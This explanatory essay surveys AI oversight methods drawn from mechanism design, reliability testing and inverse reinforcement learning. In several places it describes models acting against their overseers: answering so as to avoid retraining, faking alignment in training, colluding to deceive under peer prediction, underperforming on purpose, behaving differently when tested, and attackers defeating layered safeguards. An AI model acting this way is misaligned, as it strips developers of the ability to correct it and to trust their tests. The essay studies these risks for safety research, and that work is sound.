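Economists' standard example of persuasion concerns a prosecutor and a judge, but it works equally well with a model and a code reviewer. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are safe, and the reviewer approves a program if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The model acts to maximize approvals. If it recommends all 30 safe programs and 30 of the unsafe ones, half of its recommendations are safe, so a reviewer who knows this policy still approves all 60. If approving an unsafe program does as much harm as approving a safe one does good, the reviewer gains nothing by consulting the model.

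The reviewer can do better by committing to a stricter rule. If approval requires a 90% chance of safety, the model can add only three unsafe programs to the 30 safe ones. The reviewer has to keep to this rule even when a group of programs is 80% safe and worth approving.

AISI asks whether such mechanisms can get more information from a model that is trying to deceive its overseers, perhaps by limiting the form of its messages. It also asks how sensitive the results are to mistakes and limited reasoning, and when strategic disclosure would defeat debate between models. Training can also change a model's goals in response to its answers, a problem with little precedent in economics. A model that can predict this may choose its answers to avoid being changed.

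### Peer prediction

Overseers often need honest answers to questions they cannot check. Peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, rewards people based on how well their answers help predict other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Two models, A and B, answer a question. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of B's answer before and after reading A's. Model A's score is

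ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, A scores 1.10. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, A scores −0.69. The expert does not need to know the right answer.

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used peer prediction scores to build 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

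Peer prediction also gave mostly encouraging results as a test of honesty. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on a participant's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

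Other results were less consistent. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the share of questions on which the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy ranged from 44% to 81% (chance would be 50%). In another test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and using the results to choose one. That brings back some need for supervision, and an expert that works on those questions may not work on harder ones.

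One theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ but needs many participants and experts. With four possible answers, mild disagreement and a 5% chance of failure, its formula requires about 720 of each to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1. For free text of about a thousand characters, it requires about 800,000 of each. Fewer may be enough, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence for the method but does not follow from the second theorem.

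Neither theorem covers collusion. In one test with four participants, deceptive models scored better than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honesty still had the advantage when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Copies of one model could easily deceive in the same way, and AISI lists what counts as "independent" models among its open questions.

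Honesty here means reporting what one believes, so models that share a false belief can all score well by repeating it. The same risk affects *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which rewards several judging models for evaluating an answer truthfully and trains the answering model to agree with the majority of the judges.

### Raters with an interest in the result

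Raters in RLHF who care how the model behaves may also act strategically, exaggerating their preferences to influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two raters, one who cares only about the first quality of an answer and another who cares only about the second.

| | First quality | Second quality | Total value to the raters |
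|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters report honestly, training favours answer A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality as much as the other rater likes it, their reports on that quality cancel out, and training favours answer B. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while the other rater gets nothing.

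A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best possible result. With ten raters, the method could deliver only a tenth of the achievable benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a rule is strategyproof only if one voter always decides or the choice is always between the same two options.

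One proposed compromise takes the median of the raters' weights for each quality and allows for errors in estimating those weights. If three raters give a quality weights of 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 5 and the median is 3. If the third rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the mean rises to 35, but the median stays at 3. Under this method, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

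This result assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the model can vary those qualities independently. The method also needs more comparisons from each rater as the number of raters grows. One term in the bound on its overall error is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons per rater. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term constant. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs, and the method still needs testing with real raters.

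Other researchers propose paying raters for honest reports. Hao (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, warns that it is very hard to keep crowd workers truthful while bringing results close to the best possible over time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that contracts and performance tests are not feasible when feedback comes from anonymous users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may also be inattentive or ideologically motivated, and that a company's hiring affects whose preferences it collects.

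An incentive to misreport doesn't show that many raters do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", and many may never learn what it is. Rules that make honesty worthwhile also help little if a rater has no stable preference to report. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when someone had swapped their stated preferences, and reward models trained on unstable labels looked normal on standard measures.

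### How far the analogy goes

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that fears of AI agents seizing control do not fit what economists know about agency failures from the principal-agent literature. A reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, objected that human agents do betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. On this view, the economic evidence is reassuring only if institutions or rivals could also restrain powerful AI systems.

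Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that the economic results do not transfer easily in either direction. Economists usually measure agency failure by the agent's rent, or its earnings beyond its costs. In Carroll's example, the agent receives 50 for work that costs 25, so the rent is 25. This measure leaves out much of what people fear from AI. Carlier and Davidson also found that the models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and that small changes in assumptions can change the results.

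Another difference is that an employer changes what is worthwhile for an employee whose goals stay much the same, whereas a developer can change a model's goals through training. If training did this reliably, developers would have little need for incentives. Mechanism design becomes more relevant if a model has acquired unwanted goals that training fails to remove, especially if it behaves well in training in order to keep them.

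Unlike an employee or a piano buyer, a model also cannot decline to take part. This removes some obstacles, since the proof that no rules can secure every worthwhile piano sale relies on the right to refuse. Carroll's result holds with or without that right. But a model that cannot refuse a task might still do it badly on purpose, so the problem of hidden effort remains.

It is least clear what would count as payment. During training, a reward is a number that determines how an algorithm adjusts the model, and obtaining it need not be one of the model's goals. The developer can make that number arbitrarily negative, so Carroll's floor on pay does not apply, but the developer can penalise only the behaviour it detects. After release, a developer would have to offer something that matters to the model's goals, such as computing time or a promise not to retrain it. Researchers could test whether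 such offers change a model's behaviour by varying the offer while keeping the task the same.

Some researchers think alignment would benefit from the theory despite these differences. Qiu and colleagues call mechanism design underused in language-model research. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that recent terms for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, already have definitions in the mechanism design literature. Human raters fit the theory's assumptions better than models do, because they can refuse the work and accept money, and training does not change their interests. Research on raters' incentives has grown quickly since 2024, so it is now less neglected than applying mechanism design to models.

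## Reliability engineering: what testing and redundancy can establish

A developer who is unsure what goals a model has can still count how often it misbehaves in tests and add safeguards for when it does. Reliability engineers study how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare, and how much protection a backup adds. They define a failure as a departure from the system's specification, so a reliable system can still be unsafe if the specification is wrong.

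### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester draws n requests at random from the mix that users will send. If the tests are independent, the model passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A model that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. After 299 clean tests, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. For any other failure rate p, the number of clean tests needed for the same confidence is the n that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/p when p is small.

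| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested framework for approving AI systems, gives the first three of these figures. It advises evaluators to set the tolerable rate before they test, because otherwise they may settle on whatever limit the results support.

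These test counts assume no failures. If the model fails once, the tester needs 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. A model whose failure rate is well below the limit can also fail a test by chance. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 requests, a model that fails once in 10,000 has only a tenth of the allowed failure rate, but it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests.

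For a machine that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours rather than in individual tests. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century.

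### Failures too rare to test for

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

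Another option is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. They assumed such trends would continue and calculated how long testers would need to find the last bug that had to be fixed. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

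Some systems can be tested much faster than they are used. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years. This exception matters for language models, because a developer can run many copies at once and a popular service may handle three billion conversations within months. But Butler and Finelli add that someone has to determine whether each output is correct. This takes much longer for a long program with a subtle flaw than for arithmetic. Data from a popular service also comes only after release, when a catastrophic failure would already have done its harm.

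Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate such reliability than because nobody can achieve it. Testing cannot show that a program is this reliable, even if it is. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

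Testing is still useful for AI. If the answers are easy to check, a developer can show in an afternoon that a model mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests. The earlier argument applies to claims about disasters that must almost never happen.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

The zero-failure bound ignores everything known before the tests. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. For example, an assessor who starts by treating every rate as equally likely will, after k clean tests, give the next m tests a

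(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

chance of also being clean. After 299 clean tests, the chance of another 299 is about 50%.

Few experts can honestly state a complete prior, and the parts they invent can determine the answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach that became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, then reports the result from the least favourable prior that fits them.

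Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, has no view about how the rest of the probability is spread, and wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior places θ at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remainder just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system has its best chance of passing. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

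θ × 0.9999^n / (θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n).

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 830 clean tests to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs about 3,270, and one who starts at 10% needs about 5,710. Good prior evidence can therefore replace many tests, but only if it supports a stronger claim than the final one. If the assessor had started with 90% confidence only that the rate was at most 1 in 1,000, worst-case confidence would stay at 90% after any number of clean tests. In that worst case, good systems are just below the limit and bad ones just above it, so tests can't tell them apart.

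Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that the least favourable prior can depend on the claim being assessed. For example, the least favourable prior for a claim about the failure rate can differ from the one for a claim about the next thousand requests. An assessor who uses one pessimistic prior for every claim may therefore be optimistic about some of them.

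The method can also allow for doubts about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model in which one failure makes another more likely on the next test. If x is the failure rate and λ is the chance that a failure follows a failure, a system passes n tests with probability

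(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1).

With independent tests, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. At the same overall failure rate, that chance rises to 22% if each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and to 73% if it has a 90% chance. When failures cluster, they are separated by long runs of successes, which a tester can mistake for reliability. Salako and Zhao applied their method to a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The same problem affects benchmarks in which many prompts are rewordings of a few originals, since a model that handles one version will probably handle the others.

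Researchers have also applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving vehicles and classifiers. It is harder to apply to language models because the prior needs evidence. Assessors of ordinary software can draw on formal analysis of its code or the record of similar systems, but nobody can yet read a language model's weights the way an engineer reads code.

### Backups that fail together

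If one safeguard can't be made reliable enough, a developer can add another. Two checkers that each miss 1% of faults will both miss only 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together, can remove most of this benefit.

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable all of them. If each safeguard fails with probability p, two of them fail together with probability

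βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.00108, or about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A third checker would lower the figure that assumes independence to one in a million, but the figure that includes shared causes would stay close to 1 in 1,000, because those causes would disable the third checker too. Reducing β from 10% to 5% would lower the probability of failure more than adding any number of similar checkers.

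β is hard to measure. Showing directly that two checkers jointly miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 faults takes about 30,000 test faults, each caught by at least one checker. Showing that each checker alone misses fewer than 1% takes only 299 tests per checker without a miss. Assuming that the checkers fail independently is tempting because it avoids nearly all of this testing. Without that assumption, Srivastava recommends using the full range of joint failure rates that the individual rates allow. If one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%, they may fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time.

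Butler and Finelli show how dangerous it can be to assume independence at very low failure rates. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true rate of joint failures might be once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, and a century of testing would most likely reveal none. Experiments can show that programs fail together more often than independence predicts, but they cannot establish independence at the failure rates that critical systems require.

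AI developers now rely on the same reasoning, and several describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, any one of which might be enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. They knew of no earlier work devoted to which alignment techniques have the same weaknesses, although reliability engineers had been asking this question about machines for decades.

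Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or models that only pretend to be aligned. RLHF, a version of it that uses AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels had almost the same vulnerabilities, since all three fit into the usual way of training language models. Debate and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations, complemented each other much better. In their table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is a model that behaves well in training but generalises badly outside it.

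The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call it exploratory. It also can't supply a value for β, because a single vulnerability shared by two techniques may cause few of their failures or most of them. The analysis is most useful for deciding which combinations to test.

### The same specification, written many times

Software engineers tried to obtain independent failures through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the majority decides the output. The method assumes that programs written independently will also fail independently.

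In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. The programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

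Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models working in five coding tools and asked each for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

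Even that comparison understates the overlap, because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently, about three shared failures would be expected, but there were 419. The Python and Rust groups also had 419 each, so at least 399 of the 429 inputs must have caused two or more programs in each language to fail.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of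 radius 8. Ron and colleagues trace much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle question is hard but not ambiguous, so clearer wording might not have prevented the mistake.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Part of this improvement came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two correct programs could outvote. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. More than half of the single programs and 68% of the trios never failed.

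The figures are what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs share the circle mistake. About 31% of trios would then include at least two of them and fail on all 419 inputs, giving an average of 131 failures per trio. Voting therefore helped with the shared mistake only because most programs did not make it. If 60% had made it, about 65% of trios would have failed, and a single program would have been the better choice.

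The 200 entry tests could not have screened out the flawed programs. Passing all 200 rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, by the zero-failure bound, and even the worst program failed on 1.05% of inputs.

### Compared with the best single model

An average program is a low standard of comparison, since a developer would rather use the best one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used the best program as the standard in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

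Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected improvement. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. With the best mixed pair of models, voting gave correct results 97% of the time, but the better model of the pair was right 98% of the time on its own.

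The two experiments are compatible. In the missile experiment, some programs never failed, so no trio could have beaten the best single program there either. But nobody knew which programs those were until a million tests had run. Voting protects developers mainly when they cannot identify the best version.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying flaw, so programs that fail on different tests can still share a weakness. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. This is worrying for redundancy because a backup matters most on rare and difficult inputs. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, and it used contest problems, which are much tidier than real software.

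### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Several measurements outside programming also show correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

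That last finding seems to conflict with the programming study, in which stronger models had more distinctive failures, but the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed the same tests, and strong models avoided the simple errors that weaker ones had in common. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. For two accurate models, these are mostly questions with a very tempting wrong answer, and perhaps some where the official answer is mistaken.

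Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers attract every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one. For each question, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers coincide, then checks whether a particular pair agrees more often than that. This is the right comparison for finding out whether two models are unusually alike. But a developer choosing safeguards should care about the total overlap, because two checkers that make the same mistake will both miss the problem, whether or not every other model would too.

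In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting could not identify it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula used earlier for related test-takers, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. But some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors, even though neither made a mistake.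 The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the people forecast similarly uncertain events.

Shared errors also affect AI systems that judge other AI systems. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A developer who uses a second model to check the first should measure the errors they share on questions with known answers, as well as each model's accuracy.

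### Use, attack and updates

All these calculations assume that tests resemble use. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests in a certain language and on no others, and that this language makes up 1% of the tests but 20% of actual requests. The model's failure rate is 0.1% in testing and 2% in use, and it has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests. Reweighting the tests would fix this case, but a developer can only correct for differences it knows about. Reweighting also can't correct for a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

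The calculation is even less reliable against attackers because they choose their inputs. If one in 10,000 random requests gets past a safeguard, an attacker who sends 30,000 has about a 95% chance of success. Under the zero-failure bound, a developer would need about the same number of tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Real attackers need fewer attempts because they search for weak points, and a request that works once may work again for everyone. Srivastava notes that the chance that someone will attempt an attack also changes in response to the safeguards, so results hold only for the version tested and the effort spent attacking it.

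A second safeguard helps less against attackers than against ordinary faults. An attacker who can see whether an attempt succeeded will keep looking for a request that defeats both safeguards. If the two rarely fail on the same ordinary requests, that is only weak evidence that no such request exists. A more relevant measurement is how often attacks designed for one safeguard also defeat the other.

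Updates cause a different problem because the clean tests were run on the old version. Repeating 2,995 automated tests after each update may be easy, but repeating months of observed use is not. Srivastava proposes listing the components that each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change to one tool does not invalidate all the evidence. A major change to the model itself would still invalidate any evidence that depends critically on it.

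Conservative Bayesian inference offers a partial remedy. Salako and Zhao cite extensions of it for cases where a new system replaces an older one. The old system's record counts to the extent that evidence shows the new system is an improvement. This suits a repair to one part of an ordinary program, because engineers can often show that the rest is unchanged. But retraining a language model can change its behaviour on requests the developer never meant to affect, so the developer would need evidence that nothing important had got worse before relying on the old model's record.

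## Inverse problems: what behaviour reveals about goals

Failure counts measure how often a model fails in situations that someone has already tested or seen in use. Knowing the model's goals would help a developer predict its behaviour elsewhere, and researchers can try to infer those goals from what it does. This is an inverse problem, which means working back from effects to causes. A medical CT scanner, for example, sends X-rays through a patient from many directions and measures how much each ray weakens. Software then calculates which tissue densities would produce those measurements.

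Alignment researchers face inverse problems when they infer preferences from people's choices in order to train models, and when they infer a model's goals from its outputs.

### Well-posed and ill-posed problems

In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem, which Bednarski and Roith (2025) apply to inverse problems in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*. A solution must exist for all possible data, it must be unique, and it must change continuously with the data, so that small measurement errors have little effect on it. A problem that breaks any of these conditions is ill-posed. Bednarski and Roith consider the last condition, stability, the hardest to deal with.

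Two equations show how little it takes to spoil an answer:

x + y = 2,  x + 1.01y = 2.01.

The solution is (1, 1). If a small measurement error turns 2.01 into 2.02, the solution becomes (0, 2). The second equation is almost a copy of the first, so the tiny difference between them determines how the total divides between x and y. The solution still changes continuously, but so steeply that the equations are almost useless with imperfect data.

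In some problems the steepness has no limit. Suppose someone calculates an object's speed from position readings with a 1-millimetre error that oscillates 100 times a second. The calculated speed will be wrong by up to 0.63 metres per second. If the error oscillates ten times as fast, the speed will be wrong by up to 6.3 metres per second, even though the position readings are no less accurate.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds an assumption about what the solution is like. The best-known version, which the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov introduced in 1963, penalises large values. For the two equations, with b as the second measurement, it chooses the x and y that minimise

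(x + y − 2)² + (x + 1.01y − b)² + 0.01(x² + y²).

| Second measurement | Exact solution | Regularised solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | (1, 1) | (0.995, 1.000) |
| 2.02 | (0, 2) | (0.995, 1.005) |

The regularised answer hardly moves because the last term favours small values, not because the data pin it down. If the true values were 0 and 2, the measurement of 2.02 would be correct and the regularised answer would be badly wrong. In Bayesian terms the penalty is a prior, and its weight of 0.01 suits someone who expects x and y to be around 1 in size and measurement errors to be around 0.1. According to *Bayesian inference for inverse problems*, the art is to add just enough prior information to get a satisfactory result.

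### From Kalman to inverse reinforcement learning

A control engineer normally starts with a cost function, such as tracking error plus fuel use, and calculates the controller that minimises it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question of which cost functions a given controller would minimise. This problem is called inverse optimal control. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the idea from Kalman to economists of the 1970s, who wanted to recover people's preferences from their decisions, and then to machine learning.

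Behaviour sometimes reveals nothing about how much weight an agent gives to one of its goals. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (Nakano, 2020) gives an example in which any action takes effort and makes the outcome worse. The agent does best by doing nothing, however much weight it gives to saving effort, so an observer can't infer that weight from its inaction. Nakano proved that, for a broad class of systems, behaviour determines the weight uniquely and stably if the agent sometimes acts without reaching the limits of what it can do.

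*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought the question to machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its policy. The policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment, and the reward function gives each choice a number. The agent chooses actions to maximise its total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later is worth 9 now.

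Ng and Russell found that the same policy can be optimal under many reward functions. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour. To exclude such answers, they proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. The preference for a wide margin works like regularisation, because it is an assumption that the behaviour cannot confirm.

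Other ambiguities are less obvious. Suppose a coding agent can test a program or skip testing, and receives a second reward when it releases the program.

| Reward function | Action | First reward | Reward at release | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Run tests | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| F | Skip tests | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| G | Run tests | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| G | Skip tests | 11 | −5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

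At γ = 0.9, the two functions give the same totals, so an agent with either one runs the tests, even though G gives a large immediate reward for skipping them. G adds 9 for skipping and subtracts 10 one step later. Discounted by 0.9, that later loss is worth 9 at the time of skipping, so it cancels the gain.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes the general form of this pattern. Each state s has a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and the reward for moving from s to s′ changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here Φ is 10 once the agent has skipped the tests and 0 otherwise. After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering, so only the potential of the starting state affects the total. This effect is the same for every path from that state, so the best policy doesn't change. The paper also shows that any other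 change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, could alter the best policy in some environment.

### Using several agents or environments

The table suggests that we could tell F from G by watching a less patient agent with the same reward function. At γ = 0.5, an agent with F still runs the tests, while an agent with G skips them.

Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They assumed that agents sometimes choose the worse action, but do so less often when it is much worse. How often an agent makes each choice then shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. Observing one agent is still not enough to determine the rewards. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 100%, so ten quantities remain undetermined, one for each state.

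With two agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or environments, the reward is usually unique except for an added constant. In the coding example, let a be the advantage of running the tests in the first reward and b its advantage at release. In one simple version of the theorem's setting, the logarithm of the odds that the agent runs the tests equals a + γb. An agent with γ = 0.9 that runs the tests 92.4% of the time gives

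a + 0.9b = 2.5.

Function F (a = −2, b = 5) and function G (a = −11, b = 15) both fit the first equation. A second agent with γ = 0.5 runs the tests 62% of the time, which gives a + 0.5b = 0.5. Only F fits both equations.

Uniqueness does not guarantee stability, though. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.91, the two equations would be nearly identical, as in the example with x and y. The agent would run the tests 92.8% of the time under F and 93.4% under G, and telling these apart would take several thousand observations. Cao and colleagues note that the reliability of their result depends mainly on how much the equations differ, and that estimates of a policy always contain some error.

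Hadamard's other condition, that a solution exists, gives the observer a way to check the assumptions. A third agent supplies a third equation for the same two unknowns. If no values of a and b come close to satisfying all three equations, the agents do not share a reward function or do not choose the way the observer assumed.

The observer also has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer them together with the reward. In a toy environment with only two observed policies, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted both policies. About 40% of these functions generalised poorly to new tasks. Demonstrations from more policies narrowed the possibilities to the true discount factors.

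An experimenter can also learn more about the reward by choosing the environments. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can change the effects of actions at will needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. If only a fixed set of environments is available, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

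### Ambiguities that do no harm

It may not matter that several reward functions fit the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. A developer who only wants the best policy for the same environment and discount factor can use either reward function, F or G, and get the same answer. Skalse and colleagues worked out which ambiguities remain with each of several kinds of data, and which of those are tolerable for each use. Most kinds of data are good enough for finding a best policy in the original environment.

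Their results for new environments are much less reassuring. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability, and its average reward is 1. The behaviour reveals only this average, so the rewards for the two outcomes could be 1 and 1, 101 and −99, or −99 and 101. If the environment changed so that outcome 1 occurred 90% of the time, the average reward would be 1 in the first case, 81 in the second and −79 in the third.

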